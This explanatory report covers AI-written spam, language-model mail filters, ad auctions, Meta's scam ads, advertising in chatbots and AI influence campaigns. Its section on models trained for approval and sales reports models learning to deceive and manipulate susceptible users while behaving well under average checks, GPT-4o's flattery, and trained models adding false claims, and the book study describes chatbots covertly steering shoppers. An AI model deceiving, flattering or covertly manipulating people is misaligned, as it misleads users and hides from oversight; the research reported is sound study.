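AI spread to bulk spam first, probably because spammers need thousands of variations on one message to get past filters that look for copies, and AI produces them for almost nothing. A payment fraudster writes a few short messages, each of which may bring in a large sum, so saving ten minutes of writing matters little. Short messages also give detection software less text to analyze, which may have lowered the estimate for payment fraud. The sample contains only mail that Barracuda caught, so it can't measure how much AI-written fraud got through.

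Criminals seem to have used AI mainly to improve their existing methods. Hao, who led the study, told Columbia Engineering that criminals were improving spelling and grammar rather than changing their strategies, which makes spam harder to detect and possibly more convincing. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, is not worried about AI-written spam as long as it consists only of text.

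The FBI's report for 2025 has a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses are about 4 percent of the total reported. The true share could be much higher, since someone who pays a well-written false invoice usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

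### Language models as mail filters

A language model can also judge whether the story in an incoming email is plausible, which a filter that weighs individual words can't do. Conventional filters do badly against careful spear phishing. When Czybik and colleagues exposed the university's commercial filter to their messages, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

Heiding and colleagues gave two models 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and asked how suspicious each was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email written by AI or by human experts. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails from public collections, which the researchers had expected to be easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of the AI-written emails that the study had sent to real people, and 2 percent of another set that Claude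 had written. Lowering the threshold for flagging an email would not have fixed the problem with that second set, because GPT-4o gave those emails an average suspicion score of 24 out of 100 and the legitimate emails an average of 22.

So a capable model can recognize phishing that fools people, but two leading models of the same year performed very differently. The perfect record on legitimate mail is also weak evidence, because a filter that wrongly flags one good email in ten would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about 15 percent of the time, and no company could use such a filter. Even a much lower error rate can produce many false alarms. Each month, 15 million emails get past UC San Diego Health's gateway. If 15,000 of them were dangerous, a filter that caught 97 percent of those and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest would produce about 150,000 false alarms a month, or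 about ten for every dangerous email it caught.

Independent tests from 2026 suggest that false alarms and unreliability are still problems. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that language models working alone often flag too much legitimate mail. Bartell (2026) gave the same suspicious emails to the public versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini six times. ChatGPT processed all of them but scored them inconsistently. Copilot processed fewer, but was accurate and consistent on those it did process. Gemini often returned partial or garbled answers. A mail server needs the same answer every time, so a company would have to build a good deal around these chatbots before relying on them.

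Test data are another weakness. *JEV vs. LLMs* (November 2026) compares models on 1,500 labeled emails from a public collection, showing them only certain details of each email and not the full text. It warns that its results may not hold for company mail, other languages or business email compromise by wire transfer, which are the cases where a better filter would help most. Companies rarely publish their mail, and false invoices are too rare and varied to make a good public collection.

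*User-Centric Phishing Detection* proposes a system that, for each incoming message, retrieves some of the recipient's past legitimate mail, looks up the reputation of the domains and links involved, and gives all of it to a language model along with the message. Paul Graham's earlier personal filters also learned from each user's own mail, but a language model can make better use of that history. It might notice that a supplier who has always written in German, on the first of the month, is suddenly writing in English about an urgent change of bank. The drawback is that the filter has to read people's private correspondence.

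Even a filter with full access to the mailbox can check only what the mail contains. If a fraudster has taken over a supplier's account and copies the supplier's style, the only thing wrong with the message may be the bank account number, which only the supplier can confirm. The text an AI filter reads can also mislead it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows that poorly chosen instructions from the operator alone can make an AI mail agent miss nearly all phishing.

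### Passwords and payments

Password theft is the part of this problem that defenders can solve. If a company requires security keys or passkeys for every login and removes weaker ways to get into accounts, it no longer has to recognize each new phishing email, and better writing doesn't help attackers steal logins. The remaining work is mostly getting companies to adopt these methods and to handle lost devices carefully.

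Defenses against payment fraud are much less stable, because a payment has no equivalent of the domain that a passkey checks. An account number on an invoice looks the same whether it belongs to the supplier or to a thief. The nearest equivalent to a passkey is a rule that employees must call a number already on file before changing a supplier's bank details. Like a passkey, the rule relies on something the two sides agreed on before the suspicious message arrived, but it also depends on employees following it when they read that the director is waiting and the deal closes at noon. As AI writing improves, such messages become more convincing, and the text filters that might stop them have to improve just as fast.

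The largest losses in the FBI's figures are of this unstable kind. Investment fraud, business email compromise and fake technical support together account for about two thirds of the total, and they generally work by persuading people to send money themselves. A company can make its bookkeepers follow a rule about phone calls, but nobody can impose one on a retired couple who believe they have found a good investment. Fraudsters also reach such people through advertisements, texts and phone calls, which mail filters don't screen.

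Defenders can still step in after the persuasion has worked. Under Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, the FBI looks for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment fraud and notifies them. HSToday reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 per person. The work is slow because the FBI notifies victims one at a time, and it has to reach them before their money is gone. A bank can sometimes hold or recall a wire transfer, but most of the money in investment fraud is now sent as cryptocurrency, which usually no bank can recall once the thief has it.

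## Advertising from ad blockers to chatbots that sell

Scammers who can't get past a mail filter can buy ads instead. Mailbox providers earn nothing from spam, but advertising platforms are paid by the people who want to persuade their users, so they lose revenue when they refuse an ad. They still have reasons to refuse some ads, since cheated users may leave and honest advertisers don't want to compete with frauds, but they have to weigh those reasons against the lost revenue.

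### How an auction picks an advertisement

Many online ads reach the screen through an automatic auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes one. Advertisers name the most they will pay for a click, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5. The system weights each bid by how relevant it expects the ad to be, and the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays. In a standard version of such an auction, the platform ranks ads by

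score = *b* × *p*

Here *b* is the advertiser's bid per click and *p* is the predicted probability that this user will click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $4 and the platform expects 1 percent of viewers to click. The shop's score is 4 cents per showing. A seller of insoles bids $3 for an ad that promises to cure back pain in a week, and the platform expects 2 percent to click. The insoles score 6 cents and win. The seller pays the lowest price per click that would have matched the shop's score, which is 4 cents divided by 2 percent, or $2.

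The insoles win because their promise attracts clicks, and the formula doesn't account for whether the promise is true. An advertiser can also ask the platform to look for likely buyers, which makes *p* the probability of a purchase. That suits the advertiser better, but a customer who regrets buying the insoles still counts as much as one who loves the shoes. The platform could subtract something for refunds and complaints, but it would have to decide how much income to give up.

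Clicks can mislead advertisers too. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ads in ChatGPT had a reasonable click rate, but that "the problem came after the click."

### The contest over ad blockers

Users can try to avoid advertising altogether with an ad blocker, usually a browser extension with a filter list of the web addresses that ads load from and the parts of a page that contain them. The blocker cancels any request a page makes for something on the list. Publishers responded with scripts that detect when an ad hasn't appeared, then display a request to turn off the blocker or block access to the article. Blockers then added rules to disable those scripts.

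*The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) analyzed this contest as a security problem. It described four states and six possible moves between them, each a technique that publishers or blockers could use, and proposed several new moves for blockers. Some borrowed from rootkits, malicious programs that hide from other software on the same computer. Browser extensions have more power than the scripts on a web page, so a blocker can remove an ad and hide the removal from those scripts.

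Another proposal relied on laws and industry rules that require ads to be recognizable to people. A publisher can keep changing the code behind an ad, but if readers can see the word "Sponsored", a program that examines the page as it appears on the screen should be able to find it. Storey and colleagues built prototypes of three techniques, which blocked ads and escaped detection. Their reasoning suggests that users should be able to keep blocking ads as long as ads stay recognizable and users control their browsers.

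Florian Tramèr and colleagues were less hopeful. *AdVersarial* (2018) agrees that a blocker has to look at the displayed page to escape the contest over disguised code. But small changes to a picture, which a person may hardly notice, can make an image-recognition program misjudge it. Tramèr's team altered ads, ad labels and ordinary content in this way and misled all seven detectors they tested. In one attack, a Facebook user could upload an altered picture that caused the blocker to remove somebody else's post. The researchers concluded that the new contest probably favors publishers. A publisher can install a blocker and test altered ads on it in private, which is easier than sending thousands of test messages through a mail provider's filter.

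Filter lists remained the usual method, however, and the companies that control browsers ended up mattering more than either side's image recognition. Google makes most of its money from advertising and also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. Chrome extensions could once use their own code to examine each request and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, a set of rules that Google phased in during 2024 and 2025, an extension gives Chrome a list of instructions in advance and Chrome does the blocking. Google cited privacy, security and speed as reasons for the change, and a malicious extension could indeed abuse the old power. But the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, no longer works in Chrome, so its users had to accept a reduced version or move to a browser such as Firefox, which kept the older method.

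Google also owns YouTube, which in 2023 began refusing to play videos for some people who used blockers. Browser extensions can't remove ads inside phone apps. So people who choose their browser carefully can still block most ads on ordinary web pages, but ads have become harder to block wherever the company that sells them also controls the software that displays them.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

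A platform can remove a fraudulent ad for everyone, while an ad blocker protects only the person who installs it and removes honest ads too. Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, describe in unusual detail how the company approached this task. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, and the articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

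In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to another document, its users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. If both estimates are right, scammers paid about $1,280 per million showings, 16 times what it cost in 2008 to rent a botnet to send a million spam messages advertising pills. They could hardly have paid that much unless each showing earned them far more than a spam message did.

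Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, called the 10.1 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. User reports are a flawed measure of harm, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these. For comparison, Hotmail had built its spam filters on about 100,000 labels a day.

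Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. To see what that implies, let *q* be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, *H* the harm from leaving a fraudulent one in place and *L* the loss from banning an honest one. A ban is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

At *q* = 0.95 the two sides are equal if *L* is 19 times *H*. So the threshold makes sense only if banning an honest shop is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on. Spam filters have used even stricter thresholds, such as the 99.9 percent in Microsoft's 1998 experiment. But a missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, while an investment scam can take someone's savings.

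Suspicious advertisers below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction. If the platform halves the insole seller's score in the example above, from 6 cents to 3, the shoe shop wins. The insole seller can still win by bidding more than $4, but would then pay $4 per click instead of $2. Somewhat like postage on email, the penalty removes scams that earn little and leaves those profitable enough to cover it, and the platform makes more money from each scam that remains. Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue for Meta.

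Other documents suggest that Meta limited how much revenue it would give up to stop suspicious advertisers. In the first half of 2025, according to Reuters, the team that vetted those advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward that limit. Ads that Meta considered a higher legal risk were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months, so even with no mistakes, the team could have removed ads worth only about 4 percent of that. Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

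Meta reduced scam advertising from China when it tried. About 19 percent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. The defense ended because Meta withdrew it, not because scammers overcame it. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered it disbanded.

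Meta's own AI could also help a scammer write better ads. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters, placed ads that asked people whether they wanted a return of 10 percent a week. He bought them through agencies that knew he intended to break Meta's rules, and they reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's software generated ten variants with AI-made pictures or new text, including the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run them all and spend his money on whichever performed best, but he declined. If the advertiser is selling a fraud, a system that tests variants this way will tend to find the most effective lie. Meta's personalization also made people who clicked on scam ads likely to see more of them, according to the documents.

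### Identity checks, regulators and courts

Mail providers made spam easier to control by checking which domain had sent it. Advertising platforms can similarly check who is paying for an ad. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that the company would lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by blocking advertisers. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of revenue already came from advertisers Meta considered verified.

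Taiwan did require verification. Regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent and impersonation scam ads by 94 percent. These declines can't be attributed to verification alone, because Taiwan also scans ads with its own AI and runs a portal where citizens report fraud. In Meta's own tests in markets with such rules, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent.

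When unverified advertisers could no longer reach people in Taiwan, Meta's system showed their ads more often in other countries, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. Its staff concluded that verification would only move scams from one country to another unless Meta enforced it everywhere.

Regulators also have trouble seeing which ads a platform shows. Japanese officials judged Meta's progress by searching its public ad library. Meta's staff found out which keywords people in Japan used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this removed the ads from the platform as well as from the library. But it also made the officials' searches a poor sample of the ads on the platform, because Meta had removed the scams they were most likely to see.

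In the United States, the pressure has come mostly from lawsuits, with mixed results. The attorney general of the U.S. Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over ads for pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a stock and then sell it. The plaintiffs said Meta's AI tools had enabled schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million, but the judge found that federal securities law barred their state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. In a related case, brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

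In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta has a fair point about the limits of filters, but the documents raise the separate question of how much fraud it chose to tolerate.

In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* (Washenko, 2026). The state alleges that Meta profited from such ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A judgment would have to be large to change Meta's incentives. The company's documents show that it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, less than it earned in two months from the ads it considered a higher legal risk.

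### Models trained on approval and sales

A language model trained to please or persuade may learn to deceive people without anyone intending it. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behavior with approval. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on average conversations could easily have missed the problem. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings, but in others the models became manipulative in subtler ways.

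A milder version of this happened in a real product, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users and journalists noticed within days because the flattery was obvious.

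In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for customers, voters and readers. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, two statements for a real candidate or two posts about a real news story. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people who commented on the two texts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the texts that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared the new texts with the original product description, biography or article to look for problems such as false claims.

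The paper's summary reports three results:

- a 6.3 percent gain in sales, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9 percent gain in votes, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric
- a 7.5 percent gain in engagement, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behavior

The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The table below covers only models trained with text feedback. It shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, and what share of texts contained false product claims (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

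| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in every case but the last, though most of the changes were small. The 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more false pitches in every 1,000. Some of the errors were minor. In one, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The models made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

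Real people also preferred the product descriptions that El and Zou's Llama model wrote after training, choosing them over its earlier ones in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. But the simulated customers saw only the pitches and could not check them against the product. A real customer can return a watch case that turns out to be plastic and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore applies best to claims that buyers can't easily check, such as what a supplement does for the heart. Sellers who test thousands of AI-written ads and keep the ones that sell best apply the same kind of selection, even if they never train a model.

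### Books recommended by a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer real shoppers. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

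One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In another, the researchers told it to persuade people to take sponsored books. They also tested two variations of the persuasive chatbot, one with a warning and a "Sponsored" label and one with instructions to hide what it was doing.

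Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
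| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade. The effect was similar for all five models.

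The warning and label lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also ran the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different people, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. They suspect people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. Some participants may also have seen the label without thinking of it as a sign of bias, which would make them seem less aware than they were.

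Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with search, the open persuader led about 39 more shoppers per 100 to choose sponsored books, and the secretive one about 18 more. A company worried about angry customers or regulators might still choose the secretive version, because people who noticed bias in the open one could usually name the book being promoted. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percent of participants in the three persuasion groups switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar, compared with almost no one in the search group.

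The chatbots seldom lied. They praised sponsored books and linked them to what the person had said. In the openly persuasive version, they also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book. They raised doubts about other books or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to talk down the alternatives, although the experiment can't show that this caused their choice.

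In the experiment, the chatbot strongly steered people's choices but did little direct harm. A similar share of each group, between 30 and 39 percent, kept their book instead of taking the dollar, so those the chatbot had persuaded seem to have valued their choice as much as the others did. Taking one popular novel over another also cost them nothing. It is unknown whether a chatbot could sell a bad loan as easily, because people might be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, a real seller could match products to people instead of promoting them at random.

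### Why a blocker can't remove the sales pitch

An ad blocker works because a web page keeps the ad separate from the article. The ad has its own address or its own box, so the blocker can remove it and leave the rest readable. If a chatbot favors a sponsor when it recommends running shoes, the ad is part of the answer. A blocker could delete the sponsor's name, but the remaining text would still describe the other shoes slightly unfavorably.

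A legal duty to label sponsored products would help a blocker find them, but it would not reveal what the chatbot had left out about other products. To detect those omissions, the blocker would need to know what the chatbot would have said without a sponsor, which only the operator can easily find out. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest rules for the operator, such as separating recommendations from commercial aims or letting independent auditors examine the chatbot's instructions and behavior.

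### Advertising in ChatGPT

Microsoft began showing ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google later added them to its AI search answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, based on the late August rate, and reported that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases.

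OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's safeguards:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI labels them and keeps them visually separate.
- Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but no conversations or personal details.
- Accounts that belong to minors, by the user's own statement or OpenAI's prediction, get no ads.
- Ads stay away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.
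- Users can turn off personalization, pay for a plan without ads, or give up some free messages a day to avoid ads.

OpenAI has since added that it tries to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

The software also keeps ads and answers separate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the answer while another turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model reads the chat and selects candidate ads. If this works as OpenAI describes, ChatGPT with ads is closer to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment than to the persuasive one, and a blocker could in principle remove the ads from a web page.

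OpenAI also decides how long the separation lasts, which is the weak point. Its advertising principles include a promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Reece (2026), a blogger, described the principles as an attempt to limit the conflict between ads and users, but objected that a company that earns money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more of them. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with chat advertising once called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

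OpenAI is already testing one of these, Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that a business sponsors. This is more open than a hidden pitch because the user has chosen to talk to a seller. But in the book experiment, more than half of the participants still took a sponsored book in the version with a warning and labels. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between advertising and ordinary answers more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

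Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions on plans with and without ads and comparing the answers. If answers on the free plan consistently favored advertisers more, that would be evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise. If answers favored advertisers equally on every plan, this test would miss the bias, and an auditor would need access to the instructions and training that produced the answers.

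## Fake accounts and ranked feeds in politics, since 2016

Most people now see political posts in a feed ranked by a platform. Outsiders can distort that feed with fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, and the platform itself can distort it by ranking hostile posts higher because people react to them. A platform can remove a fake account much as a mail provider blocks a spammer, but to correct its own ranking it has to change the criteria it uses to rank posts.

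### Judging accounts one at a time

Early detection programs looked at each account separately. They measured things like the account's age, its number of followers, how often and at what hours it posted, and how repetitive its posts were. Like spam filters, they were trained on examples that people had already labeled, then scored each new account. The best known was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Many studies of elections used its scores to count bots, which are accounts run by software.

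Other researchers disputed those counts. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts they knew to be bots or people. It mistook many bots for people and many people for bots, did worse on accounts in languages other than English, and gave the same account different scores at different times. In 2023 Chris Hays and colleagues showed that very simple rules did almost as well as elaborate detectors on the standard test collections. The detectors had probably learned quirks in how researchers gathered the accounts, so their high accuracy on those collections was weak evidence that they would work on other accounts.

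When bots are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags, as with a mail filter, and inflate the estimated number of bots. If 2 percent of accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of human accounts will flag 6.7 percent of all accounts, more than three times the true share. On a platform with no bots, it would flag 5 percent.

Language models make fake accounts harder to detect because they can give each one its own biography, slang and opinions. Operators can also take over accounts that already have a history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked Facebook page called Kenya Watchtower that was originally named Farmtown5 and apparently came from a supplier. Many other fake accounts were run by people. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that posed as Americans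 online in 2016, employed people to write its posts, so even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged the accounts they ran.

### Looking for accounts that act together

So platforms also compare accounts with one another. A program lists the links, images and phrases each account has posted, with the times, and measures the overlap between every pair of accounts. If two strangers each share 10 links a day, picked at random from 10,000 in circulation, they will have an average of 10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01 links in common a day. If two accounts share eight of the same links within a minute of each other, one person probably controls both. The program groups such pairs into clusters for investigators to examine.

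Real people don't pick links at random, however. Supporters of a party read the same websites, and a trade union may ask thousands of members to post the same sentence at noon. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) admit in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that malicious coordination is hard to tell from a genuine movement, which also often grows in sudden bursts.

AI also helps fake accounts evade the test. A model can word the same message differently for every account and post at irregular times, so neither the text nor the timing matches. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to go further and train their accounts to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns. This would probably make the accounts less effective, since accounts that rarely support each other do less to make an opinion look popular.

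The company that runs a language model can see some coordination that a social network can't. One user, whom OpenAI linked to the Russian media network Rybar, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. To X, the accounts could have belonged to six people with similar views, but OpenAI had a record of one user requesting all the posts. Some attackers avoid this by running a model on their own computers.

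Social networks still catch careless operators. *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected two groups of X accounts that it thought came from China. One group reposted a message from the other, and accounts from both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X had apparently suspended them before OpenAI pointed them out.

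### What the Russian campaign of 2016 achieved

Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Gregory Eady and others on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

This is good evidence that the fake Twitter accounts changed few votes. It doesn't cover the agency's work on Facebook or the Democratic emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked. A survey also can't rule out an effect too small to detect but large enough to matter in a very close election. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency wanted to spread distrust, which it could do even if nobody changed their vote. But the result makes it hard to argue that a large number of fake posts has a large influence.

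### The warning about swarms

Schroeder and 21 co-authors wrote in *Science* in January 2026 that AI could remove the limits that held the Russian campaign back. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. One person could run thousands of such personas. The agents could map a community, join it, win followers over months, and test millions of small variations in a message.

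The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which makes sense when those others reached it independently. If 50 members of a parents' forum separately report that a school is unsafe, a reader has good reason to worry. The reader may be just as worried when one operator wrote all 50 reports, despite having learned almost nothing.

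Defenders can't simply respond with friendly swarms of their own. According to Schroeder and colleagues, feeds tend to promote outrage and fear over careful argument, and honest campaigners can't use impersonation. A flood of well-meant AI posts could also crowd out the human conversation it was meant to protect. They propose constant monitoring for coordination, with outside audits, and stronger ways to prove that an account belongs to a person. They aim to make attacks more expensive and riskier, since they don't expect to prevent them all. They doubt that platforms will do this unprompted, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue.

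Critics object that earlier predictions of this kind failed. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded from a review of the 2024 elections that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI. Inga Trauthig, who studies propaganda, told The Guardian in January 2026 that most of the political propagandists she interviews still use older technology. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford AI professor, told the newspaper that he found the swarm scenario entirely plausible. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also reports that deceptive AI images and videos were rarer in 2024 than researchers had expected, but argues that the focus on deception draws attention away from other uses, such as flooding a debate with one side's message.

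By October 2026, Schroeder saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), he and a different team expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and AI supplying translation and volume.

### AI campaigns and their measured reach

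The campaigns exposed in 2026 fit that description. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay on one platform) to 6. The table shows four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Reported reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably Chinese, on American trade and technology policy | Most posts got little or no observable engagement | 1 |
| "Fish Food", linked to Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt | Top of 3 |
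| "Trolling Stone", defending a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post, but some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", probably Russian, on African politics | About 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |

The posts in the "Fish Food" batch came from the same prompt, so their quality is unlikely to explain why some did so much better than others. The account behind the most-viewed post had over 600,000 followers, and the one behind the least-viewed had 827. OpenAI concluded that an account's existing audience mattered more than the use of AI. In "Trolling Stone", operators had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account, but hardly anyone responded.

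AI has made the writing easy, but an audience is still hard to get. Much of the disagreement about swarms is about whether AI agents can build their own audiences. If they can, the record so far is a poor guide to future campaigns. Otherwise, attackers will still have to buy popular accounts or get their material into the news, and defenders can watch for both.

"No Bell" took the second route. Its articles appeared under the byline Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he existed. An editor might have stopped the series by calling the university.

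A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October went further with less help from AI. It was the first operation that OpenAI had rated 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators controlled a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the center's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A detector of AI text or automated accounts would have found little wrong with that work.

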